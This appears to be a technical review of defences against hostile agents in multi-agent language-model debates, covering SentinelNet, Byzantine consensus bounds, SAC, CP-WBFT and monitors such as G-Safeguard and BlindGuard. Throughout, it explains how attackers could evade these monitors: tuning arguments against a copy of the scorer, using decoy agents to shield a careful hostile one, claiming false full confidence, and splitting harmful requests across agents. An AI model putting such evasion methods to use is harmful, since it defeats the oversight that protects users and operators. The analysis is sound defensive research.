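The scorer seems to do better against attacks it was trained on, which were the first three. Feng and Pan describe those three as weaker and the other three as stronger, but the difference in training fits the figures at least as well. Under the persuasive attack, which was in the training data, average accuracy rose from 0.70 in round one to 0.90. Under AutoInject, which wasn't, it rose from 0.74 to 0.86. The supposedly weaker attack had therefore left the group less accurate in round one, and the group then recovered further from it. A gain of 9 to 14 points against unfamiliar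 attacks would still be useful.

Feng and Pan's accuracy results don't establish how much of these gains came from the filter, because they don't include debates under the same attacks, over the same three rounds, with the detector switched off. Without it, the five honest agents might have recovered some accuracy through ordinary debate, despite the three hostile ones. Or the hostile agents might have lowered accuracy further, in which case the filter's effect was larger than the reported gains.

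According to the abstract, SentinelNet recovers 95 percent of system accuracy. If this means accuracy in round three as a share of accuracy without an attack, the figures are about 92 to 97 percent for the attacks used in training and 85 to 91 percent for the others. If it means the share of lost accuracy that the group regained, the figures are lower, at about 73 percent under the persuasive attack and about half under AutoInject.

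The breakdown by dataset doesn't quite match the overall ranges either. No dataset falls below 0.85 under the unfamiliar attacks, but the overall range for those attacks starts at 0.83. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusion.

### How often the detector is right

According to the abstract, detection is "near-perfect" and comes close to 100 percent within two rounds. In the results section, detection accuracy across the six datasets ranges from 85.9 percent on CommonsenseQA to 92.1 percent on MedMCQA. These accuracies roughly match the false positive and false negative rates, so it is hard to explain the abstract's higher figure as a different way of counting the same errors. That figure could be the share of hostile agents on a blacklist by round two, but Feng and Pan don't publish that number.

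The lower figures are still respectable. In a hundred groups of eight, the detectors would miss 27 to 42 of the 300 hostile agents and flag 40 to 65 of the 500 honest ones. The harm from wrongly excluding honest agents depends on how much the group needed them.

The scorer did best on MedMCQA, which was not in its training data, and worst on CommonsenseQA, which was. Its ability to spot bad arguments evidently carried over to a new subject. Feng and Pan break down their detection figures by dataset rather than by attack, so it is unclear from those figures whether the ability also carries over to new kinds of attack.

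They also compared SentinelNet with two other defences. G-Safeguard, which looks for anomalies in the graph of interactions between agents, classified 68 to 73 percent of agents correctly, and AgentSafe classified 74 to 79 percent correctly. A detector that flagged no agents would score 62.5 percent, only a little below G-Safeguard.

That is weak evidence against monitors that can see the network. Feng and Pan don't say whether they trained G-Safeguard on the debates that SentinelNet learned from, and a detector does worse on unfamiliar data. They also describe AgentSafe in one place as a way of managing information in a hierarchy and in another as safety guidelines in the agents' prompts, so it is unclear what they tested.

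### Time and computing cost

Debates took 26.94 to 30.38 seconds without the detector, and detection added 1.23 to 1.52 seconds, or about 5 percent. Feng and Pan's text gives these as times per round, but their table caption refers to five rounds. If the times cover all five rounds, the delay per round is one-fifth as long, though the percentage is the same.

A small delay is plausible, because a 3-billion-parameter model that outputs one number needs far less computation than a 72-billion-parameter model writing an argument. But every sentinel adds to the total computation, even if they run in parallel on their own machines and the group waits only for the slowest one.

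Feng and Pan acknowledge that the overhead grows with the square of the number of agents. When every agent checks every other, *n* agents make *n*(*n* − 1) checks per round, which is 56 for the eight-agent group, 240 for sixteen agents and 9,900 for a hundred. Each agent's share grows more slowly, from 7 checks to 15 to 99. Feng and Pan give no timings for large groups and suggest that the method suits smaller applications such as medical diagnosis, where the security justifies the overhead.

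### Attackers who know about the detector

All six attacks came from earlier work, and none was built to get past SentinelNet. Feng and Pan consider three ways an attacker might adapt and answer each by argument rather than experiment.

The first is imitation, in which a hostile agent copies the style of good answers. SentinelNet argues that the scorer responds to meaning and would detect inconsistencies over several rounds. That may be true for crude imitation, but the scorer is only a 3-billion-parameter model. A hostile agent built on a much larger model could test many versions of a false argument on its own copy of the scorer and send the highest-ranked one.

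An attacker might also distort the discussion a little at a time. Feng and Pan expect the ranking, repeated by several independent detectors, to catch even minor lapses before they add up. This relies on the detectors making different mistakes, but they all run the same trained scorer. Feng and Pan also overlook that the ranking is relative, so a hostile agent can look dishonest and still stay off the blacklist if *k* other members of the group look worse.

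SentinelNet claims to resist collusion because its detectors judge each contribution independently and its fixed cut-off limits what a coalition can do. But a fixed cut-off can also help a coalition. If *k* is 2 and three agents are hostile, two of them can write obvious nonsense and take the bottom two places while the third argues carefully. In Algorithm 1, a sentinel ranks all the agents afresh each round, including blacklisted ones, so the two decoys can keep shielding the third. Removing blacklisted agents from the ranking would stop this, but then the sentinel would have to exclude *k* new agents every round until hardly any were left.

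Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Persuasion from Within* that other filters on incoming messages only partly reduced the harm from a hostile agent trained to persuade. They did not test SentinelNet, which might do better, but it would be unwise to assume so.

### The judge that remains

SentinelNet distributes detection among the agents, but not the final decision. Feng and Pan measured accuracy by majority vote, yet their setup also includes a judge agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, that reads the arguments and gives the final answer. The procedure does not have the judge consult the sentinels' blacklists. If the judge reads all eight arguments, it may be persuaded by the three that the honest agents have learned to ignore.

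*MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates in which three of five agents colluded on a wrong answer and a model produced the group's final answer. On questions that the group had answered correctly without an attack, the final answer became wrong in 28.30 percent of cases. Only 3.26 percent of the honest agents that started with the right answer abandoned it during the debate. Most of the damage therefore seems to have come from how the group combined its answers, and better filtering between the honest agents could not have prevented much of it.

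The judge could run the same scorer and discard the worst arguments before deciding. That would close the gap with little extra work, but one component would then be judging the agents for the whole group, which SentinelNet was meant to avoid.

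## The case for scoring neighbours and discarding the worst answers

Feng and Pan trained a scorer and tested whether it caught bad arguments. Decades earlier, researchers in distributed computing had studied the more basic problem of how many hostile members a group can contain before no procedure can protect it, and which simple rules work up to that limit. Several recent protocols for language-model agents borrow from that work. In the protocol closest to it, each agent scores the answers it receives and discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to a fixed number. This protocol comes with a proof about the answers that remain.

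### Why one traitor in three is too many

The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals who are camped around an enemy city and can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals are traitors. A commander sends an order to the lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order the commander sent.

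With three generals, a single traitor makes it impossible to guarantee that loyal lieutenants will agree with each other and obey a loyal commander. Suppose Lieutenant 1 hears "attack" from the commander, but Lieutenant 2 reports hearing "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander sent two different orders, and Lieutenant 1 can't tell which. The commander may be loyal, so Lieutenant 1 has to attack whenever the commander says "attack". By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat whenever the commander says "retreat". A traitorous commander can therefore split them by sending each a different order.

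Adding a fourth general solves the problem. The three lieutenants tell each other what they heard from the commander, and each follows the majority of the three reports. If one lieutenant lies, the two true reports outvote the false one. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal, so they have the same three reports and reach the same decision.

In general, a group needs at least 3*m* + 1 members to cope with *m* traitors. For example, six generals can't cope with two traitors, because three can't cope with one. If six could, then three could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six.

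By this bound, the group of eight agents can cope with two traitors and would need ten members to cope with three. But the bound depends on traitors telling different things to different members, which a hostile agent can't do in a debate with one shared transcript. Unforgeable signatures also remove the bound.

The bound concerns agreement, which is a weaker goal than a correct answer. Lamport and colleagues point out that a few traitors can swing a majority vote only when the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, "in which case neither decision could be called bad". That doesn't carry over to a question with a right answer, because a group that narrowly tips from the right answer to a wrong one has failed even if its members all agree.

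### Dropping extreme values

The generals' procedure needs a great many messages when there are several traitors. A cheaper rule exists for members that each hold a number, such as a temperature reading, and want to settle on a common value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks*, analysed a version called W-MSR. In each round, a member does the following:

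1. Collect the neighbours' values and sort them.
2. Among the values above its own, remove the *F* largest, or all of them if there are fewer than *F*. Do the same with the smallest values below its own.
3. Take a weighted average of its own value and the values that remain.

*F* is the number of hostile neighbours that the member is prepared for. If it has no more than *F* hostile neighbours, every value it keeps lies within the range of the honest members' values. A value above that range could survive only if *F* others were at least as high, which would take *F* + 1 hostile neighbours. So honest members discard a sensor reading of 1,000 degrees, but a hostile member can still pull the group towards any value inside the honest range.

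The filter can also discard the honest values that would have brought the group into agreement. Whether this happens depends on the network's *r*-robustness, a property of its topology that Zhang and Sundaram (2011) introduced in *Robustness of Information Diffusion Algorithms to Locally Bounded Adversaries*. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two non-empty sets of members that don't overlap, at least one set contains a member with at least *r* neighbours outside that set.

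In one example, LeBlanc and colleagues divide eight members into two camps of four. Each member is linked to the other three in its camp and to two in the other camp. Suppose everyone in one camp holds the value 0, everyone in the other holds 10, and nobody is hostile.

With *F* = 2, a member holding 0 sees three 0s and two 10s. Both 10s are above its own value, so it removes them and averages the 0s. Members holding 10 do the reverse, so neither group ever changes its value. This happens because the network isn't 3-robust. A network of eight has 3,025 possible pairs of sets, and it fails the definition if even one pair does. The two groups here are a failing pair, since no member has more than two neighbours outside its own group.

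With *F* = 1, the same member removes one 10 and keeps the other. The plain average of four 0s and one 10 is 2, so its camp moves to 2 and the other camp moves to 8. After another round, the camps are at 3.2 and 6.8. The gap shrinks by two-fifths each round, and everyone approaches 5.

Counting separate routes through the network would not have revealed the deadlock. The network looks sturdy by that measure, because an attacker would have to remove five members to cut it in two. LeBlanc and colleagues give another network of eight that is 3-robust even though removing only three members would cut it.

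They also worked out how much robustness the filter needs when each honest member may have up to *F* hostile neighbours. If hostile members tell everyone the same thing, (*F* + 1)-robustness is necessary and (2*F* + 1)-robustness is sufficient, but some networks between those two levels fail. If hostile members can tell different neighbours different things, the network left after removing them must be (*F* + 1)-robust.

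This leads back to the generals. A complete network of *n* members has a robustness of *n*/2, rounded up, which is the highest possible. Without the *F* hostile members, *n* − *F* remain, so the condition is

⌈(*n* − *F*)/2⌉ ≥ *F* + 1,

where the brackets mean rounding up. It holds exactly when *n* is at least 3*F* + 1.

### Language models that don't follow the rule

These proofs assume that honest members follow the rule exactly, and a language model following a prompt may not. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, asked groups of 4 to 16 agents to settle on one of the whole numbers that members had started with. No number was better than another, and no agent was hostile. Of 600 runs, 41.6 percent ended in a valid agreement within 50 rounds. The rate was 67.4 percent for Qwen3-14B and 15.8 percent for Qwen3-8B, both small models.

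Merely warning the agents that some members might be hostile lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 percent. With real adversaries in the group, the agents usually ran out of time and rarely settled on a corrupted value.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, likewise found that prompted agents failed to agree in settings where theory guarantees that some algorithm would succeed. Wrapping the agents in classical filters improved agreement, though how much depended on how robust the topology was. This suggests leaving the filtering to ordinary code and using the model only to write and judge answers.

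### Who supplies the score

A classical filter can't work directly on multiple-choice answers, because neither B nor C is extreme and nothing lies halfway between them. Each answer first needs a numerical quality score. In CP-WBFT (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*), the agent that wrote the answer scores it. In DecentLLMs (Jo and Park), a separate panel does. In Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC; Lee and colleagues, May 2026), each agent that receives the answer does.

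| Protocol | Who scores an answer | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| CP-WBFT | The agent that wrote it | Agents adopt a more confident neighbour's answer, and the answer with the highest average confidence wins |
| DecentLLMs | A panel of evaluators | The answer with the highest combined score wins |
| SAC | Each agent that receives it | The receiver drops up to *F* answers that score below its own, then revises |

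### CP-WBFT and the six malicious agents

In CP-WBFT, an agent first switches to the answer of a more confident neighbour, if it has one. The protocol then averages the confidence of each answer's supporters and picks the answer with the highest average. The number of supporters only breaks ties. If six agents answer 40 with confidence 0.7 and one answers 45 with confidence 0.9, the group's answer is 45.

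Zheng and colleagues measured confidence in two ways. In the simpler one, they asked the model for a number between 0 and 1. In the other, they trained a small classifier to predict from the model's internal activations whether its answer was correct. With the classifier, CP-WBFT appeared to tolerate six malicious agents out of seven. On mathematics questions in a complete network, the share of agents with the right answer rose from 14.29 to 100 percent.

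The "malicious" agents weren't hostile, which weakens the result as evidence against the one-third bound. They were copies of an older model, Llama 3 8B, answering as well as they could, so they were faulty at worst. The honest agent was Llama 3.1 8B. Zheng and colleagues also picked the ten questions for each test to separate the stronger model from the weaker one. The starting figure of 14.29 percent is one-seventh, which is consistent with one agent being right every time and the other six being wrong every time.

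So the classifier had to pick out the one good answer from agents that weren't trying to fool it. It did this fairly well, with about 85 percent accuracy on a wider set of mathematics answers. Trusting the most confident agent is sensible when one strong agent is surrounded by weak ones.

The version that asks agents for a confidence figure used GPT-3.5 Turbo for the six "malicious" agents and GPT-4o mini for the honest one. In a complete network, 70 percent of the agents' first answers to the mathematics questions were right. Even if GPT-4o mini never made a mistake, the "malicious" agents must have been right at least about 65 percent of the time. The prompt for these agents also told them to assess their confidence honestly.

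The topology results also need careful interpretation, because the protocol still depends on an aggregator that sees every agent. In a star network with a faulty agent at the centre, only two of the seven agents ended up with the right answer, yet the group's result was right on every question. This is possible because the last step compares all seven agents' confidence, regardless of how they were linked, and some component has to collect those figures.

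Lee and colleagues tested CP-WBFT with a dishonest agent that always reported a confidence of 1.0 and gave as its answers a weak model's old responses to unrelated questions. On AIME 2025, a set of hard competition problems, one such agent among seven reduced average accuracy in a complete network from 61.9 percent to zero.

The rule causes the collapse because every honest agent in a complete network has a neighbour that reports the maximum confidence, so it switches to that neighbour's answer. The protocol doesn't check whether the answer makes sense, so one liar can overrule six honest agents in the same way that one strong agent can overrule six weak ones.

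The classifier version would be harder to fool by typing in a number, but it needs access to every agent's internal activations. An adversary that runs its own model could refuse to supply them or send false ones.

### DecentLLMs and the panel of evaluators

Jo and Park separate writing from judging. Worker agents answer the question without talking to each other, and evaluators then give each answer five marks, each out of 20, covering contradictions of known facts, invented facts, departures from the instructions, conflicts with the context and faulty logic. The evaluators share their marks and combine them using the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the evaluators' sets of marks. With a single mark per answer, this would be the ordinary median.

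A median protects against extreme marks. In Jo and Park's worked example, eight honest evaluators gave one correct answer totals between 66 and 100, and a hostile evaluator gave it 0. The average of these nine totals is 78.9, but the combined score was 88.2. The hostile evaluator also gave 100 to a hostile worker's answer, which still ranked last with 28.5.

However, a plain average would have picked the same winner. When Jo and Park added more hostile evaluators, the geometric median kept choosing an honest worker's answer until there were seven hostile evaluators and eight honest ones. Based on the published totals, a plain average would have worked with five hostile evaluators and failed with six, so the geometric median tolerated one more in this example.

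It also failed while the honest evaluators were still in the majority. A median limits how far a minority can shift a score, but honest evaluators' marks can vary so much that a limited shift is enough to change the winner. The evaluators here disagreed a good deal. One wrong answer received 49 from one honest evaluator and 100 from another, and finished ahead of two correct answers. Jo and Park call for more reliable scoring.

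DecentLLMs correctly answered 71 of 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Jo and Park compared this with scores of 64 and 50 for two systems in which a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on it. They didn't run those systems, but assumed that the leader would propose an answer of a certain middling rank and that the others would accept it, so the gap partly reflects that assumption.

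The evaluators were also much stronger than most of the workers. The panel included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, while the workers were small open models, some with about a billion parameters or fewer. Jo and Park don't report how many questions the evaluators would have answered correctly themselves, and if it was more than 71, the workers added nothing.

### One round of SAC

SAC has no panel and asks no agent to rate itself for the others' benefit. Agent *i* starts with an answer *r*ᵢ to the question *x* and scores it from 0 to 1. In each later round, it receives its neighbours' answers and does three things. It scores each neighbour *j* with its own scoring function φᵢ, which is a prompt to its own model:

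*s*ᵢ(*j*) = φᵢ(*x*, *r*ⱼ).

It lists the neighbours *N*ᵢ that score strictly below its own answer, and drops the *F* lowest on that list, or the whole list if it is shorter:

*L*ᵢ = { *j* in *N*ᵢ : *s*ᵢ(*j*) < *s*ᵢ(*i*) }

*R*ᵢ = *N*ᵢ without the *F* lowest members of *L*ᵢ.

Finally, its model *M*ᵢ writes a new answer from the question, its current answer, and the remaining answers with their scores:

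new *r*ᵢ = *M*ᵢ(*x*, *r*ᵢ, the answers and scores from *R*ᵢ).

The prompt for this last step lists the remaining answers from highest to lowest score. It instructs the agent to prefer high-scoring answers but to keep its own if it believes it is correct.

Suppose seven agents can all read one another, as in many of Lee and colleagues' tests, and *F* is 3. Agents 1 to 4 are reliable and answer B, agents 5 and 6 are faulty, and agent 7 is hostile. The table shows two receivers, with invented scores.

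| Sender | Kind of agent | Answer | Agent 1's score | Agent 1's decision | Agent 5's score | Agent 5's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Reliable | B | 0.80 | Its own answer | 0.60 | Keeps it |
| Agent 2 | Reliable | B | 0.90 | Keeps it | 0.65 | Keeps it |
| Agent 3 | Reliable | B | 0.85 | Keeps it | 0.55 | Keeps it |
| Agent 4 | Reliable | B | 0.70 | Drops it | 0.70 | Keeps it |
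| Agent 5 | Faulty | D | 0.25 | Drops it | 0.30 | Its own answer |
| Agent 6 | Faulty | A | 0.40 | Drops it | 0.20 | Drops it |
| Agent 7 | Hostile | C | 0.75 | Keeps it | 0.45 | Keeps it |

Agent 1 finds four answers below its own score of 0.80 and drops the lowest three. Agent 5 gives its own answer a low score, so only agent 6's answer falls below it.

SAC is less strict than SentinelNet, which always excludes a fixed number of agents permanently. In SAC, an agent that rates its neighbours' answers as highly as its own drops none of them, and exclusions don't carry over to the next round. But SAC still needs a value for *F*. In every test, Lee and colleagues set it to 3, exactly the number of faulty and hostile agents in the group.

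### What the proof covers

Lee and colleagues state that every answer an agent keeps is guaranteed to score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. This holds if the network is (*F* + 1)-robust and no reliable agent has more than *F* Byzantine (faulty or hostile) neighbours.

This is correct for a reliable receiver. Suppose agent 1 kept an answer that scored below every reliable answer, including its own. Agent 1 would already have dropped *F* answers that scored no higher, and those would all have come from Byzantine neighbours too. It would then have at least *F* + 1 Byzantine neighbours, one more than the assumption allows. The argument uses robustness only to ensure that an agent has at least *F* + 1 neighbours, so that some answers are left after filtering.

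But the scores are the receiver's own opinions. In the table, agent 1 drops a correct answer it scored 0.70 and keeps the hostile one it scored 0.75, and the guarantee still holds because 0.75 is above 0.70. In a complete network of four reliable and three hostile agents, a reliable agent could even give the other three reliable agents low scores, drop all of them and keep all three hostile ones without violating the guarantee.

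The guarantee can fail for a faulty receiver. Agent 5 gives every reliable answer at least 0.55 and the hostile answer 0.45, yet it keeps the hostile answer because it can drop only answers that score below its own 0.30. The proof assumes that the filter always removes the lowest answers, but an agent with a low self-score may remove hardly any. The proof also relies on a limit of *F* Byzantine neighbours, but that limit is defined only for reliable agents, so a faulty agent could have more.

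An agent could close the self-score gap by always dropping its *F* lowest-scoring neighbours, however it scored its own answer. Agent 5 would then drop agents 6, 7 and 3, and every remaining answer would score at least 0.60. But agents would discard good answers even in a group with no hostile or faulty members.

The protection is weakest for the agents that most need help, though it is unclear how much the gap matters in practice. Agent 5 still sees four answers for B above the one for C, so it would probably switch to B. Lee and colleagues worry about the opposite case, in which an overconfident faulty agent scores correct answers low and stays wrong.

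They also prove that the filter leaves at least one agent whose information can reach everyone else. That agent might be hostile, so the proof doesn't support their further claim that the reliable agents stay connected to one another. In the extreme case, each of the four reliable agents drops the other three, and no reliable agent hears from another. Ruling this out takes (2*F* + 1)-robustness, because the network must withstand losing *F* links to Byzantine neighbours and *F* more to the filter. A network of seven is at most 4-robust, so it could meet this stronger condition only for *F* = 1.

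### Results, and the comparison with working alone

Most of the tests used four strong agents, two weak ones and one adversary, over six rounds. The exception was HMMT-25, a set of mathematics tournament problems, where Lee and colleagues used four copies of GPT-5.6-sol and three adversaries. All the adversaries sent old answers to unrelated questions and claimed full confidence. The table gives results for complete networks. The honest majority columns show how often a vote among the honest agents produced the right answer.

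| Test | Strong model | Strong agents before talking | Strong agents after SAC | Honest majority, SAC | Honest majority, CP-WBFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems | GPT-4o mini | 81% | 78% | 78.0% | 49.0% |
| 30 common-sense questions | GPT-5 | 83% | 82% | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 68% | 72% | 74.6% | 47.2% |
| Five common-sense tests | Qwen3-4B | 53% | 56% | 56.3% | 38.2% |
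| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74% | 67% | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 100% | 93% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

SAC is far better than CP-WBFT in every row, but CP-WBFT is easy to beat here because the adversary claims full confidence, which exploits a weakness of CP-WBFT that SAC doesn't share.

On HMMT-25, all four copies of GPT-5.6-sol had the right answer to every problem before exchanging messages. Their accuracy then fell by about 7 points under SAC and by 90 under CP-WBFT. Filtering therefore limited a loss that the agents would have avoided by working alone. A simple majority vote on the first answers of all seven agents, including the three adversaries, would also have been right every time.

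The strong agents also scored lower on AIME 2025, on the 100 mathematics problems and, slightly, on the 30 common-sense questions. They gained 3 or 4 points in the two tests with Qwen3-4B. The weak agents benefited more consistently. In the complete network, their scores rose from 42 to 55 percent on MATH-500 and from 67 to 72 percent on AIME 2025. Helping the weak agents has some value if nobody knows in advance which agents are strong.

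In Lee and colleagues' test on MATH-500, the honest majority was right 74.6 percent of the time after six rounds, compared with 68 percent for the average strong agent at the start. But some or all of that gain might have come from voting alone, because a vote among independent answers also helps a group with weak members. Lee and colleagues don't report results for such a vote. This explanation is plausible because Batra and colleagues found that, without adversaries, debate beat a plain vote by only about a point.

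A single agent could attempt any of these problems alone. SAC might be more useful when each agent holds different tools or information and can't work alone. Scoring would also be harder in that setting, because the scoring prompt requires the receiver to solve the problem independently before judging a neighbour's answer. An agent that can do that needs its neighbours less, and one that can't may judge their answers poorly, although checking an answer is sometimes easier than finding it.

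The adversaries were easy to resist for any agent that looked at the content of an answer, because they didn't argue for a plausible mistake or adapt to what the others wrote. SAC also prompts agents to give only a revised answer, without an argument, so the tests reveal little about persuasion, which caused much of the damage in the earlier debates.

This may explain why adding adversaries made little difference. In a separate test with 30 problems, Lee and colleagues replaced one and then both of the weak agents with hostile ones. In the complete network, the honest majority was right 86.7 percent of the time with one adversary, 83.3 percent with two and 93.3 percent with three. They take this as a sign that robustness was limiting the adversaries' influence. But the first figure counts the votes of four strong agents and two weak ones, while the last counts only the strong agents' votes,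 so the three figures aren't directly comparable.

Results also varied between rounds. On the 30 common-sense questions, the strong agents in the complete network fell from 83.3 to 66.7 percent after one round. They were at 70.0 percent after five rounds and recovered to about 83 percent in the sixth, the round used in the main results. With so few questions, some of this variation is noise, but stopping one round earlier would have made SAC look considerably worse.

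### What the extra rounds cost

Each agent makes one model call to write its first answer. It then makes two calls per round, one to score the answers and one to revise its own. For *n* agents and *T* rounds, the total is

*n*(1 + 2*T*).

Seven agents over six rounds need 7 × 13 = 91 calls, compared with 7 if they only answer and vote. Nine agents need 117. With the same 91 calls, each of the seven agents could have written 13 independent answers, but Lee and colleagues didn't make that comparison.

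The formula assumes that an agent scores all the answers with one prompt, so the number of calls doesn't depend on how many neighbours the agent has, although the prompt gets longer with each one. But the scoring prompt that Lee and colleagues print has room for only one answer. If each agent scored every answer separately, including its own, seven agents in a complete network would need 350 calls over six rounds.

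On MATH-500, the weak agents' accuracy in the complete network rose from 41.5 to 53.0 percent by the third round, and the next three rounds added only about two points. Stopping after the third round would have taken 49 calls instead of 91.

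## The case for a monitor that sees the whole network

In SAC, two agents can read the same answer, score it differently and reach opposite decisions. A central monitor gives each agent one score by one standard, and its operator can make the whole group stricter or more lenient by changing a single threshold. If the monitor wrongly excludes an agent, the agent's owner has one decision to challenge and knows who is responsible. With five peer detectors, the owner may face five decisions, each based on different evidence.

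A central monitor can also connect events that look harmless separately. A hostile agent may tell one neighbour that a test passed and another that it failed. Both messages are plausible, and only an observer that reads both will notice the contradiction. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) describes a coordinator that splits a harmful request among different agents, so that only their combined records reveal its purpose. Human reviewers face the same difficulty. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* lists a threat in which a person approves one agent's stated aim without seeing that a second agent will call a payment service and a third will change a financial database.

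Many groups of agents already have a component that could monitor the whole network. *InconLens* (2026) counts centralised systems among the most widely used designs, and the orchestrator in such a system follows the progress of the whole task.

A central monitor has more information than the agents do when the network is a chain, a star or sparse, or when agents exchange private messages. Its wider view makes less difference in a complete network, where each agent could run the same detector and reach the same verdicts.

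### Turning a conversation into a graph

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, built a monitor that does the following after each round:

1. A text encoder turns each message into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors.
2. Each agent becomes a node in a graph, with a vector *h*ᵢ that represents its messages so far. Each channel from agent *j* to agent *i* becomes an edge, with a vector *e*ⱼᵢ that represents the messages along it.
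3. A graph neural network, a model that works on nodes and edges, updates each agent's vector using those of the agents that send it messages.
4. A classifier turns the updated vector into a probability that the agent is hostile.
5. The monitor cuts the outgoing edges of the suspects, so nobody receives their messages in the next round.

The update in step 3 is

new *h*ᵢ = COMB(*h*ᵢ, AGGR{ψ(*h*ⱼ, *e*ⱼᵢ)}).

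Here ψ merges a sender's vector with the vector of its messages to agent *i*, AGGR pools the results from all the senders, and COMB merges the pooled result with agent *i*'s own vector. An agent's score depends on its immediate neighbours after one update, and also on their neighbours after two. The same message can therefore look normal from one agent and suspicious from another, depending on what each had just read.

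G-Safeguard is a supervised classifier. It learns from labelled conversations that Wang and colleagues recorded after assigning some agents to spread false information. If it gives an agent a probability *p* of being hostile, the loss is −log *p* for an attacker and −log(1 − *p*) for an honest agent. For an attacker, the loss is 0.11 when *p* is 0.9 and 2.30 when *p* is 0.1. SentinelNet's labels recorded whether answers were right, whereas G-Safeguard's record whether the agent was an attacker. But the classifier's input is still only text, so it may partly learn to recognise wrong answers.

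### What G-Safeguard prevented

Wang and colleagues tested five models, all from 2024, in four topologies. They measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers at the start and after three rounds. The attacks planted instructions in an agent's prompt, false statements in its memory or malicious text in the output of its tools. The table gives some results for star networks.

| Attack | Model | At the start | After three rounds, no defence | After three rounds, G-Safeguard |
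|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, CommonsenseQA | GPT-4o mini | 29.06% | 48.75% | 29.06% |
| Prompt, MMLU | DeepSeek-V3 | 6.68% | 45.82% | 7.30% |
| Memory | Llama 3.1 70B | 8.54% | 50.61% | 20.22% |
| Tools | GPT-4o mini | 2.67% | 40.18% | 3.57% |
| Tools | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.67% | 16.67% | 25.00% |

In three of the five rows, G-Safeguard kept the share of bad answers close to its starting level, so the attack hardly spread. In the last row, the result was worse with G-Safeguard than without it, as it was for that model and attack in the other three topologies. The classifier was trained on conversations between copies of GPT-4o mini, so it may have misread another model's style and cut off honest agents. But it identified attackers among Claude agents well when the attack came through memory, so style can't be the whole explanation.

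The monitor also worked in groups much larger than the eight-agent groups it was trained on. In a group of 80 agents, 2.19 percent gave bad answers after three rounds with the monitor, compared with 22.81 percent without a defence. With 65 agents, the figures were 11.54 and 50.77 percent. The monitor needed no retraining because a graph network applies the same update to every node, however many there are.

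### Learning without examples of attacks

A supervised monitor may fail against an attack unlike those in its training data. *BlindGuard* (Miao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains only on honest conversations. For each agent, it joins three vectors, representing the agent's own message, its neighbours' messages and the average of all messages in the group. A small neural network turns these into a single vector *z*ᵢ.

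To create something abnormal for the network to learn from, BlindGuard adds noise to some honest agents' message vectors:

corrupted *x* = *x* + α‖*x*‖*u*.

Here *u* is a random vector of length 1, ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x*, and α is 0.8. The detector compares vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With hundreds of dimensions, *u* is nearly at right angles to *x*, so the corrupted vector's similarity to the original is about 1/√(1 + 0.8²), or 0.78. Training pulls the honest agents' *z* vectors together and pushes the corrupted ones away.

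In a real conversation, an agent's suspicion score is minus its average similarity to all *N* agents, including itself:

*s*ᵢ = −(1/*N*) Σⱼ sim(*z*ᵢ, *z*ⱼ).

Suppose that in the group of five honest agents and three hostile ones, the similarity is 1 between agents on the same side and 0.2 between agents on opposite sides. An honest agent's average is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.2)/8 = 0.70, and a hostile agent's is (3 × 1 + 5 × 0.2)/8 = 0.50. The scores are the negatives of these averages, −0.70 and −0.50, so the hostile agents rank as more suspicious. With five hostile agents and three honest ones, the ranking would reverse. BlindGuard finds unusual agents, and an honest agent would also be unusual if it were the only one with the right answer.

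The next table compares the two monitors in star networks on CommonsenseQA questions. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen hostile agent gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest one, so random guessing gives 50 percent.

| Attack | G-Safeguard AUC | BlindGuard AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 100.00% | 85.78% |
| Memory poisoning | 96.44% | 76.44% |
| Memory poisoning, after training for prompt injection only | 64.00% | 75.56% |

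G-Safeguard is clearly better against attacks it has trained on and worse against one it hasn't. That may be why it did poorly in Feng and Pan's comparison with SentinelNet.

Miao and colleagues set BlindGuard to flag exactly three agents, which was the number of hostile agents in every attack. This gave it the same advantage that SAC had from being given *F*. Another version didn't need this number because it flagged any agent that scored above a fixed threshold. Under prompt injection in a star network, 27.00 percent of agents gave bad answers with the fixed threshold, compared with 22.00 percent when BlindGuard flagged three agents and 50.33 percent without a defence. The fixed threshold is the more realistic test, and it still prevented many of the bad answers.

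With no attackers present, BlindGuard hardly changed the group's accuracy. On one set of questions, accuracy was between 88.3 and 90.0 percent with BlindGuard and 90.0 percent without a monitor. If BlindGuard was still flagging three agents, it was cutting off three honest ones with almost no loss of accuracy. That is possible when every agent can answer the question alone, but a group of specialists would lose more.

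Attackers that knew something about the monitor did only slightly better. Miao and colleagues gave them the right answer and told them to imitate the reasoning behind it while defending a wrong answer. In the star network, the monitor's AUC fell from 85.78 to 83.56 percent. But these attackers couldn't test messages on a copy of the monitor.

### Giving reasons for a verdict

An operator who cuts off an agent should be able to explain why, and a suspicion score doesn't give a reason. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents XG-Guard, a monitor that scores individual words as well as whole messages. In the paper's examples, it highlighted phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", but sometimes also punctuation marks.

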